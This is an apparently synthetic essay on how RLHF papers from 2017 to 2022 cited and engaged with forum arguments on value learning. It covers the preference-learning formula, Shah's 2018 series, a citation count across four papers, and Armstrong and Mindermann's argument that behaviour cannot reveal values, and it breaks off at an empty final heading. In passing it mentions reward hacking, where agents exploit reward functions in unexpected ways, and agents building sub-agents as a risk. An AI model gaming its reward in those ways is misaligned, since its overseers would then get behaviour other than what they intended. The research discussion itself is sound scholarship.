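# How papers on learning from human feedback engaged with forum arguments about value learning, 2017 to 2022

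## Learning from human feedback and the forum debate on value learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic developed the method between 2017 and 2022, first on simulated robots and video games and then on language models.

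In the same years, another group of writers, partly overlapping with the first, argued about whether a machine could learn what people want at all. They called the subject value learning and discussed it mostly on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and on personal blogs. Some of their arguments are quite pessimistic and appear to apply to any method that treats human choices as evidence of what humans want, as RLHF does. One would therefore expect the people building RLHF to have had some answer.

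### How the method works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The rule it learns for turning situations into actions is called its policy. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, and for Pong that function can simply use the game score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that it's much less clear how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, because the function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings. A function that only roughly captures the task often produces a robot that scores well without doing what the person wanted.

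They addressed this by learning the reward function from people. First, the policy acted, and a person compared two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long. The person marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the software discarded it. Each answer typically took three to five seconds.

The second step fits a reward model, a neural network that assigns a predicted reward to each moment of a clip. Add up those predictions over clip 1 and call the total r₁; do the same for clip 2 and call it r₂. The model's prediction of the person's choice is then

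P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. If clip 1 scores one point higher, the probability is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. When the model gives clip 1 a 73% probability, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked clip 1 and 1.31 if she picked clip 2.

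The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952. Elo ratings in chess use a related formula, in which the gap between two players' points gives the odds of one beating the other. Because predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, the learned reward has no natural zero. Adding ten points to every clip would change no prediction, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero before using them.

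"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" makes one change to the formula that matters for the forum arguments. The plain formula implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better than the other. Real raters make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, so the paper assumes a 10% chance that any given answer is random, with either clip equally likely to be chosen. This lowers the 73% above to about 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however much better one clip is. The formula and this allowance for random answers are nearly everything the method assumes about how people's answers relate to what they want.

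In the third step, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted reward as if it were the true reward. All three steps run at once, so new behaviour supplies new clips, new comparisons correct the reward model, and the corrected model changes how the policy is trained. The researchers trained three reward models and chose which clips to show by favouring pairs on which the models disagreed. They called this method crude and found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

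The method asks people to compare clips, mainly because they give consistent comparisons more easily than consistent scores, though a score out of ten would carry more information. In tests with a simulated rater, a model trained to predict comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks than one trained to predict scores, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. When researchers later applied the method to language models, they replaced the clips with pieces of text, and the three steps stayed broadly the same.

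### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a reward function, hid that function from the system, and used it only to grade the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward, though it was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as those of a simulated rater that always chose by the true reward. On one task, a four-legged walker called Ant, the humans did better than the simulated rater. They had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped.

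Some caution about these numbers is warranted because the human result on each task comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs. On two of the eight tasks, an author supplied the comparisons because time was short. The Atari results, from 5,500 comparisons per game on seven games, were less consistent. With human feedback, the system never got past the first level of Qbert. It beat the standard algorithm on the driving game Enduro because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, whereas the game itself does not reward such progress.

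The backflip shows what the method is for, because nobody had written a reward function for it. After 900 comparisons, in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. These results are a demonstration rather than a measurement, because there was no true reward to grade them against, the evidence is video, and the authors made the comparisons themselves.

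Learning from human ratings had a long history before 2017, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" claimed only to make it cheap enough for modern deep learning. The paper estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, against roughly $25 of computing for an Atari run. The last sentence of its conclusion turns to the forum writers' subject, describing powerful systems working "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

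### Value learning and inverse reinforcement learning

Value learning means inferring what people want from data about them, instead of specifying it by hand. According to LessWrong's reference entry, *Value Learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed it in 2011. Dewey's machine would consider a pool of candidate utility functions, each a rule that assigns a number to how good any outcome is. It would give each function a probability based on what it had observed, and choose actions that did well on average across the pool. Dewey rejected plain reinforcement learning, arguing that a system can maximise its reward and still miss the values the reward was meant to capture.

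The forum debate later split value learning into two forms. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defined the ambitious form as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The function has to capture what people care about well enough that a system more capable than they are could pursue it and leave them better off than they could have made themselves. Shah wanted to know whether the right behaviour could even be defined this way, so he deliberately used an unrealistic set-up with unlimited computing power and data, up to putting a person in a simulated world with false memories and watching what she does. He set aside practical worries, such as a system acting on its utility function before it has finished learning it.

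Narrow value learning has a much more modest aim, which is to produce behaviour that people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to unfamiliar situations. The backflip is clearly an example. The simplest version is imitating a person, but this is limited to that person's level of skill. Learning from preferences can go further, because people can often recognise good performance that they couldn't produce. Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, classed nearly all existing work on preference learning as narrow.

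Shah treated narrowness as a matter of degree, though. A program that learns which food someone likes is at the narrow end, and one that learns her life goals and helps her reach them is well towards the other. When the domain is every possible input, the two forms are roughly the same. A general-purpose language model trained with RLHF is therefore hard to classify, since people can ask it about anything. A reader commented under the essay that Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, used "narrow" for learning a person's instrumental goals and values, the things she wants as means to something else. Shah agreed that the definitions differed and said he had reused the word on purpose because he thought both referred to the same thing.

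Most of the debate about the ambitious form of value learning focused on inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning observes behaviour and infers the reward the agent appears to pursue. The same behaviour can have more than one explanation. A driver who takes the longer road every morning may value the view, or she may not know there is a shorter road. Christiano and colleagues considered the technique but decided it didn't suit their purposes, because it needs demonstrations and people can't easily demonstrate movement for a body very unlike their own.

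RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning therefore start from different data. RLHF uses answers to questions, such as which of two clips a rater prefers, while inverse reinforcement learning uses ordinary behavior, such as how someone drives to work. In both cases, an algorithm treats human choices as clues to a hidden reward, and somebody has to assume how the choices and the reward are related. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could count as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a human and a robot jointly pursue the human's reward, except that in their method the human can only state preferences. An argument about inverse reinforcement learning may well carry over to RLHF, but each argument has to be checked separately.

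### The 2018 series

*Value Learning*, a series of essays on the Alignment Forum, is the most convenient statement of the forum side. Its editor, Rohin Shah, was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the introduction to his later talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*, he was best known for a weekly research digest, the *Alignment Newsletter*. In issue #31, Shah (2018) introduced the series as one of three that would supply a daily post for the forum's first few weeks and teach some of the field's key ideas. The preface went up on 30 October 2018 and the conclusion on 3 February 2019.

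The essays are in three parts. "Ambitious Value Learning" has six essays and ran from 1 to 11 November. "Goals vs Utility Functions" opened on 1 December, has four essays, and covers why anyone thought an advanced AI system needed a utility function. "Narrow Value Learning" opened on 10 January and has seven essays before the conclusion.

Shah wrote much of this himself, but four of the six essays in the first part are reprints, each under a short editor's note:

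- Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, argued that a machine can't work out what people want without a model of their mistakes. The same essay also stands on Arbital, a separate explainer site, as *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*.
- Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, argued that behaviour alone is compatible with any values at all. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.
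- Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, warned about what happens when the assumed model of the data is wrong. Jacob Steinhardt had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Christiano and others.
- Owain Evans and Steinhardt applied that warning to inverse reinforcement learning. Evans had read a draft of the 2017 paper, and its authors thanked him for it.

The third part adds one more old essay by Christiano, on the difference between ambitious and narrow value learning.

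Because of the reprints, a forum post's date is a poor guide to when its idea was available. Armstrong had posted his essay twice in October 2017, once as *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* with a cross-post to LessWrong. He and Sören Mindermann also turned the argument into a conference paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A researcher could have come across the argument in any of these places, but a reference list would show only one of them.

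Shah was skeptical of ambitious value learning from the start. In the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?* he said he would argue that it was "difficult and probably not what we should be aiming for", then corrected himself to say he would add posts by other people who argued that or weaker versions of it. By the conclusion he still saw possible ways to rescue the project, but they all looked hard to him. He thought it more useful to drop the premise that a utility function is the only part of an advanced system that people can influence. Dropping it allows other designs, such as systems that follow human norms or learn what people want in particular domains. He also argued that any system meant to stay on course over the long term needs continuing feedback from people. He presented the strong claims in that closing essay as impressions and guessed that many researchers would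 disagree.

Readers were more interested in ambitious value learning, the form that Shah wanted to leave behind. The six essays on it drew 95 comments in total, by the counts in LessWrong's *Value Learning* entry. Six of the seven essays on the narrow form, where Shah had put the research closest to RLHF, drew 46. A single essay from the middle part, on whether rational behaviour implies having goals, drew 69. Comment counts are a crude measure of interest, and a foundational dispute tends to attract more replies than a survey of techniques, but most of the forum's attention was not on the method that OpenAI and DeepMind were building.

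### How the forums work

LessWrong is a public discussion site where anyone can open an account and write. Only members can post on the Alignment Forum, but everything they post there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can reply. Readers vote posts up or down. Referees don't review posts before publication, so criticism comes afterwards, in public comments with no deadline.

At its best, forum discussion works rather like peer review. Under Armstrong's reprinted essay, one commenter argued in a long exchange that the result was much less damaging than the title suggested, since plenty of natural assumptions could rule out absurd answers. Armstrong didn't accept that simple assumptions would be enough, but he said he didn't want to abandon inverse reinforcement learning. He called the essay an old post and linked to a newer research plan for getting around his own result. Someone who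 read only the essay would get a harsher view than Armstrong held by then. The reprint drew 27 comments, compared with seven for the two original 2017 postings combined.

Posts can also change after they are published. When a reader asked Shah whether his unlimited data included simulated worlds and false memories, he said yes and added a sentence to the essay. A published paper is harder to change, and its reference list is a fixed record of what its authors chose to acknowledge at the time. Forum posts have links but no reference list, and nobody is obliged to credit an idea they picked up in a comment thread.

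Several people wrote both RLHF papers and forum posts, Christiano above all. He was first author of the 2017 paper and wrote two essays in the series, one of which identifies a problem for the whole programme of learning goals from people. Even there he called the programme a particularly promising angle on AI safety. So at least some of the people who built RLHF must have known the forum arguments. But a researcher can know an argument and leave it out of a paper, build an answer to it into a method without naming it, or cite it in a list of ten references without discussing it. Determining which of the forum's arguments reached the RLHF papers, and in what form, therefore requires looking for the arguments themselves as well as for citations.

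## What the papers cite, 2017 to 2022

This comparison uses a fixed list of fourteen papers, because someone free to pick the papers could support almost any conclusion about RLHF and the forums. The list runs from the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues to a paper that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released in December 2022.

### The sample

Four of the fourteen papers date from 2017 to 2019. Two later papers are about summarising text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) applied it to entire novels.

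In 2021 and 2022 researchers turned to general assistants. OpenAI published WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues) and InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues), and DeepMind published Sparrow (Glaese and colleagues). Anthropic published a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues and two by Bai and colleagues, from April and December 2022. The remaining two papers, both from OpenAI in 2022, are by Saunders and colleagues, who trained models to write critiques, and Gao and colleagues, who studied over-optimisation.

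The citation count covers only the four papers from 2017 to 2019. The sample includes the other ten for the arguments in their text, but they are not in the table below, so its totals don't show what the 2021 and 2022 papers on assistants cited.

The three papers that followed the 2017 one are quite different from each other. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added recorded human play to the method. They estimated that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time, and a system that explores at random rarely produces clips worth comparing. They therefore trained the policy to imitate an expert player before asking anyone to compare clips. The combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine Atari games and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. On Montezuma's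 Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, training on comparisons alone made no progress. Most runs used a simulated rater that chose by the true game score.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out a research programme of learning a reward model from a user's feedback, training an agent on it, and having agents trained this way help people judge harder tasks. They listed five obstacles and ten ways to address them, and compared their plan with six rival approaches. A paper like this, which ran no new experiments, has far more occasion to discuss other people's ideas than an experimental report does.

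Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and asked raters to pick the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. Raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model 88% of the time for cheerful continuations and 86% of the time for descriptive ones. Summarising news articles and Reddit posts took 60,000 choices, and the results were more mixed.

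The reference lists of these four papers amount to fewer than four independent observations, because citing habits belong to people and laboratories, and the papers overlap in both. Sixteen people account for their 26 author credits. Each of the three later papers has three of the 2017 paper's six authors, and all four papers come from OpenAI, DeepMind or both.

The sample follows the work that led to language-model assistants, because that is what people usually mean by RLHF. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Shah edited the 2018 series, were publishing on reward learning in the same years, and a sample of their papers might well cite the forums more often.

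### The count

The line between a forum post and other informal writing isn't obvious, so the forum column in the table includes only posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A separate column includes personal blogs, Arbital pages, and reports or web pages from independent research institutes, provided they are about AI alignment. The column for academic versions includes papers in which an author restates their own forum essay on value learning. A clear example is Armstrong and Mindermann's conference paper, which argues that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants.

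| Paper | Date | Status | References | Forum posts | Alignment blogs and institute reports | Academic versions of forum essays on value learning | 2018 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | June 2017 | Peer-reviewed | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | November 2018 | Peer-reviewed | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leike and colleagues | November 2018 | Preprint | 184 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
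| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | Preprint | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 334 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 334 references in the four papers, one is to a forum post. Blogs and institute reports bring the total to eight, or 2.4%, all in the same paper. The other three papers cite no such sources, so an average across the four would be misleading.

Some of these numbers depend on which citations the rules count. Leike and colleagues also cite a personal blog post by Alex Irpan, but the table omits it because it's about the practical failings of reinforcement learning. The table also omits a 2016 paper they cite, in which Owain Evans and two co-authors tried to infer the preferences of "ignorant, inconsistent agents". Evans's essay in the 2018 series is about the same difficulty, but the paper attempts a solution.

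*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is harder to classify. Christiano and Steinhardt were among its authors, and three of the four papers cite it, but it is a list of research problems for machine learning researchers and doesn't restate any of the essays in the 2018 series. A 2018 paper by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei raises a similar question. It covers amplification, a way of combining a person with copies of an AI system to answer questions the person couldn't answer alone, which Christiano had first worked out on his blog. If both papers counted as carriers of forum ideas, every row in the table would have at least one, whereas under the strict rule there is only a single link between the two literatures.

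The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because most of these authors had little chance to cite the 2018 series. The 2017 paper came out more than a year before the series. Ibarz and colleagues wrote for a conference that takes submissions in the spring, months before the first essay appeared. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* is dated 19 November 2018, eight days after the last essay on ambitious value learning and well before the ones on narrow value learning. Only Ziegler and colleagues published after the series was complete, about seven months after Shah's conclusion, so the last column contains only one real test of whether researchers would cite it.

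None of the four lists includes any copy of Christiano's essay on goal inference, although the reprinted essays had been available for longer. Leike and colleagues cite other pages from Arbital and Christiano's blog.

### What the citations are for

Most of the safety references in the 2017 paper appear in one sentence, where Christiano and colleagues connect the difficulty of writing a reward function to recent concerns about misalignment. They cite three works there: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell in *Scientific American*, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They cite "Concrete Problems" again when they describe a simulated Pong player that was trained on comparisons collected only at the start and learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They cite the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning among the related work. By contrast,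 21 of the 45 references are to earlier work on learning from human ratings and preferences, which they were trying to improve on.

Ibarz and colleagues follow the same pattern but cite fewer safety works. They cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Tom Everitt's doctoral thesis on reward hacking, their term for an agent finding unexpected ways to collect reward. They cite a collection of anecdotes about digital evolution to support the point that agents also exploit hand-written reward functions. Bostrom, Russell's article and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning no longer appear in the references.

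*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* has eight informal references. Three are in the introduction, in a single bracket that cites eight works for earlier taxonomies and problem definitions. They are *The value learning problem*, a report by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); a second MIRI report, by Jessica Taylor and others; and Christiano's blog post *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. Soares's report is the reference closest to the subject of the forum debate, and the paper cites it once, in that bracket.

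Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 report *Coherent extrapolated volition* proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Leike and colleagues cite it in half a sentence, beside two works by Bostrom, to show that philosophers had taken up the alignment problem. They treat Dewey's 2011 proposal just as briefly, crediting it with the first formal treatment of that problem. In a list of things that can go wrong, they include the possibility that an agent builds other agents to help it, and cite an Arbital page on optimising processes that arise inside a larger system. They also cite a page from Ought, a research non-profit, when describing a rival approach that imitates an expert's reasoning step by step.

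That leaves the LessWrong post, by Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, and a MIRI web page called *Embedded agency*, by Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Both are cited in a paragraph on MIRI's theoretical research into what it means for an agent to reason well when it is part of the world it reasons about. Leike and colleagues take this research seriously. They describe its aims and allow that its formal tools might be necessary for verifying agents that design their own successors, but object that even complete answers would not be enough to align an agent in practice. They cite Garrabrant's post for the view that, for now, answers to such questions serve more as "intuition pumps" than as direct solutions. The post, the only one from a forum among the 334 references, is therefore about the theory of agents and not directly about learning values. Demski and Garrabrant also ran *Embedded agency* as a series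 on the Alignment Forum that autumn, but the citation gives MIRI's web address.

The link to the value learning debate is Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. Leike and colleagues cite it in their account of inverse reinforcement learning, one of the six rival approaches, for the claim that the problem is impossible to solve in full generality. Much earlier in their own paper, they state that their plan assumes a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They don't mention the impossibility result there, though it might seem to bear on that assumption too.

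Ziegler and colleagues twice cite three safety proposals together: amplification, debate (in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner), and the plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In the introduction, the citations support the point that an agent will need natural language to help people supervise it. In the conclusion, they support the claim that learning rewards for language is a step towards such methods. The paper treats all three proposals as goals to work towards and discusses none of them in detail.

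The three earlier papers all cite *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that did much to define the technique. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper does not, and its review of earlier work instead covers reinforcement learning for translation, summarisation and dialogue. The papers' connection to the technique at the centre of the forum debate was already weakening by the time they reached language models, and someone reading only the 2019 paper would have no cue to look for that debate. A reader who followed the references could still reach it in two steps, going first to Leike and colleagues and then to Armstrong and Mindermann.

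A partial check of the 2020 paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* points the same way. The paper's reference list is alphabetical, and its first 49 entries, from Bahdanau to Raffel, include no forum posts or personal blogs. They include the amplification paper, cited for the idea of training systems to help people evaluate outputs, and a 2020 paper by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan that tries to unify many kinds of human feedback in one formal account. Ng and Russell, Armstrong, Bostrom and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" do not appear in the 49 entries. The check stops before the point where Russell, Soares and Yudkowsky would be listed, so the totals exclude this paper.

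### Preprints and refereed papers

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly without waiting for referees. A peer-reviewed paper appears in a journal or at a conference after referees recommend accepting it. Most machine learning papers start as preprints, and conferences later accept some of them. The papers by Christiano and colleagues and by Ibarz and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Those by Leike and colleagues and by Ziegler and colleagues are preprints.

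All eight informal references are in one preprint, which sets out a broad research programme and has 184 references. The other preprint reports an experiment and has 48 references, none of them informal. Referees may keep forum posts out of reference lists, but four papers are too few to separate the effect of peer review from the effect of the kind of paper. The kind of paper looks to me like the better explanation, because the only paper that cites informal alignment sources is also the only one that surveys the field.

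Researchers in this field routinely cite unrefereed work. Ziegler and colleagues list 29 of their 48 references as preprints, though conferences had accepted some of them. These preprints have the same form as refereed papers, with an abstract, named authors and a reference list.

Leike and colleagues cite three submissions still under anonymous review, an article in *Wired*, and a web page documenting a run of Super Mario World in which the player makes the game execute arbitrary code. To estimate the cost of annotating every film ever made (about $50 million), they cite a blogger's calculation of how long it would take to watch them all. They also cite a LessWrong post, so they had no rule against doing so. For Armstrong's argument, though, they cite the conference paper and neither of his 2017 posts, so a count of forum links alone would miss their citation of his argument.

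### Larger studies

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, can cover far more publications than a hand count. Kirchner and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse alignment research as a whole in *Researching Alignment Research*. The totals above don't draw on their results, and four reference lists are too few to confirm or contradict them.

The two approaches suit different questions. Software can show which groups of authors cite each other across thousands of documents, which is necessary for judging how separate the two literatures were overall. It is less reliable for determining how a paper uses a citation. A program that searched *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* for references on value learning would find Soares's report at once, because the report's title contains the phrase, but it would have to process the surrounding sentence to identify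 the report as one of eight citations in a bracket.

A hand count depends on one person's judgment in doubtful cases and, like the software, misses conversations. Leike and colleagues, for example, thank people at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, for discussions, and Christiano and Evans by name for detailed feedback.

### Four grades

Because citations and arguments can come apart, the comparison of each forum argument with the papers uses four grades:

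- Engaged with: the authors state the argument and respond to it, by answering it, conceding it, testing it or changing their method because of it.
- Cited in passing: the authors cite a source for the argument, but the text does no more than mention it or report its conclusion.
- Present without citation: the authors make the argument, or a recognisable part of it, without citing a forum post or an academic version of one.
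- Absent: the text contains neither the argument nor a citation of it.

Each grade applies to one argument in one paper, so a paper can have several grades. Leike and colleagues engage with MIRI's theoretical research by raising an objection to it. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann in passing, reporting the conclusion as a problem for inverse reinforcement learning without asking whether it also affects a reward model trained on other kinds of feedback.

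The same paper makes an argument without a citation. It calls for algorithms that adapt to the way people give feedback, but notes that an algorithm can't learn to interpret feedback unless it already knows how to. This is close to Christiano's point about modelling people's mistakes. The sources it cites nearby are experiments showing that people are poor at giving numerical rewards.

When an argument is present without citation, the grade records only that it is there. The argument may have come from the forums, from a conversation, or from the authors' own work on the problem. For example, the allowance for random answers in the 2017 paper is a small model of human error, but a statistician who had never heard of LessWrong might well have added it.

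An argument counts as absent from a paper that raises only a general concern about imperfect human judgment. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, warn that fitting their raters' choices doesn't show that those choices "capture what we really care about", but they don't discuss whether behaviour can reveal a person's values. Their warning is related to the forum argument but lacks its distinctive claim that more data of the same kind would not help. Without this rule, almost every paper on human feedback would appear to contain the whole forum debate.

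## The argument that behaviour cannot reveal values

Stuart Armstrong made the most sweeping claim in the forum debate in his essay "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever". He argued that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what she wants without assuming something about how she makes decisions, and that a suitable assumption could give her any values at all. A rater's answers about video clips are behaviour too, so the claim seems to be a problem for RLHF as well as for inverse reinforcement learning.

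Armstrong began with an agent simple enough to describe completely. It presses button A until an outsider flips a switch, then presses button B until the outsider flips the switch again, and keeps alternating until it shuts down. The agent may want A pressed, and the switch overrides it as coercive brain surgery might override a person. It may want B pressed, and the switch frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys, and it acts rationally throughout. All three readings fit the agent's behaviour, and no further observation could distinguish them, because the observer already has the agent's whole program.

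One reader objected that a thermostat has more going on inside it than this agent does, and another asked what his retractable pen wants. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially ones people haven't examined much, behave like the buttons in that they are swayed by things that may or may not be relevant to them. The objection to the example is reasonable, but the general argument doesn't depend on the buttons.

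### Planners and rewards

The general argument divides a person into two parts. Her reward function gives a score to each thing she might do in each situation, and stands for what she wants. Her planner is whatever turns those scores into actions, including her skill, her habits, her biases and her mistakes. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π her policy for every situation she could face, then

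p(R) = π

The observer sees only the agent's policy, π, and wants to know its reward function, R. Different combinations of reward function and planning process can produce the same policy, just as different pairs of numbers can add up to ten, so the policy alone doesn't determine R.

In the conference version of the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward compatible with a policy if together they produce it. If a woman uses an office drinks machine every morning and always chooses tea over coffee, at least three quite different planner-reward pairs are compatible with her behaviour.

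| Pair | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How the planner chooses | What she drinks | What a robot serving her reward would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward | Tea | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Tea, whatever the rewards | Tea | Either |

Watching her for another year wouldn't help, since all three pairs predict tea every morning. Changing her circumstances wouldn't help either, because each pair can be adjusted to fit whatever she does. If the price of tea rises and she switches to coffee, the rational pair needs a reward that takes account of price, the anti-rational pair needs the same reward with its sign reversed, and the indifferent planner needs one more line in its list of what to do.

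The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so the zeros in the table could be any numbers, including a large reward for coffee. This gives the general result that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann give a more believable example than the anti-rational pair, which requires an office worker who wants coffee and unfailingly picks the worst drink. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet when she could have folded. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. Other evidence about Alice would normally show which reward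 she has, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone using it already relies on a great many assumptions about how people behave.

They also connect the result to probability. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, a statistician would average over the possible planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The last term is how likely each planner was to begin with. We can't learn this by observing π, because the formula is meant to explain π. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a version of David Hume's point that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

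They measure the loss from getting the reward wrong as regret, which is the value of the best possible policy under the true reward minus the value of the policy the machine follows. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that a machine that knows nothing about the reward can't rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible. In the drinks machine example, if the drink she wants is worth 1 and the other −1, bringing the wrong one has a regret of 2. A robot that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever drink she wants, and with no knowledge of her reward it can't guarantee anything better.

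Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't give a unique answer, but the older ambiguities are less serious. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves a person's preferences in the same order. If the coffee machine is always broken, an observer learns little about her preferences when she chooses tea, but can repair the machine and watch again. This works only if she chooses rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity comes from not knowing how rational she is, and they show that watching her in more situations doesn't necessarily remove it.

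### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data, because infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. They usually prefer the simpler ones. "She likes tea and picks what she likes" sounds simpler than the alternatives, and Armstrong at first thought that simplicity might help here too.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A program can generate the policy by running the planner from any compatible pair on its reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few fixed lines of code can also turn the policy into a bad pair. To make the indifferent pair, the program copies the policy into the planner and sets every reward to zero. Another pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy would take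 and 0 to any other, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Negating the reward and having the planner minimise it turns this into an anti-rational pair.

If, for example, the shortest program for a person's behaviour were a million bits long and the extra code took 200 bits, each of these bad pairs would need at most 1,000,200 bits. The pair that most people would consider reasonable can't be much shorter than a million bits, so simplicity can favour it only slightly, if at all.

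Negating both the planner and the reward in the reasonable pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged, and it adds almost nothing to the program's length. A preference for short programs therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The observer knows the policy perfectly, but nothing about the planner.
- The world consists of discrete states with a finite number of actions, and the person follows a fixed rule, though the set-up can imitate memory and random choice.
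- The programming language can express the basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, in short programs. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair has a one-character name, and in that language the result would fail.
- Simplicity means Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time as well as program length wouldn't help, although for two of the three bad pairs they need a planner that can read the reward function's code.

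The last assumption matters most for machine learning, where researchers discourage complicated models with a range of penalties known as regularisation. In his editor's note to the reprint of Armstrong's essay, Shah cautioned that the proof doesn't clearly extend to all of these penalties, though he thought it suggested that the others would fail too.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity picks the wrong answer also depends on a conjecture they don't prove, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the bad ones. They argue that a reasonable pair has to record the exact size of every bias, including how much more an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate than their offers for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both across cultures and within them, so any one reasonable pair has to include many choices that behaviour doesn't dictate.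 Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple method for centuries without finding one, which Armstrong and Mindermann call indicative but not a proof.

One objection on LessWrong was that the same reasoning would cause problems for physics. A physicist explains events by combining initial conditions with laws. She could instead start from an empty void and adopt a single law listing everything that ever happens, which would take hardly more code than the shortest theory. Yet people still trust simplicity in physics, and the reasonable pair might be the shortest program for human behaviour, however long it is. This objection exposes the weakness of the conjecture, but the comparison with physics is limited. Predicting events is much of what a physical theory is for, whereas all the pairs here predict a person's behaviour equally well. A value learner has to discard the planner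 and act on the reward, so it matters a great deal how the two are separated.

### The argument in the RLHF papers

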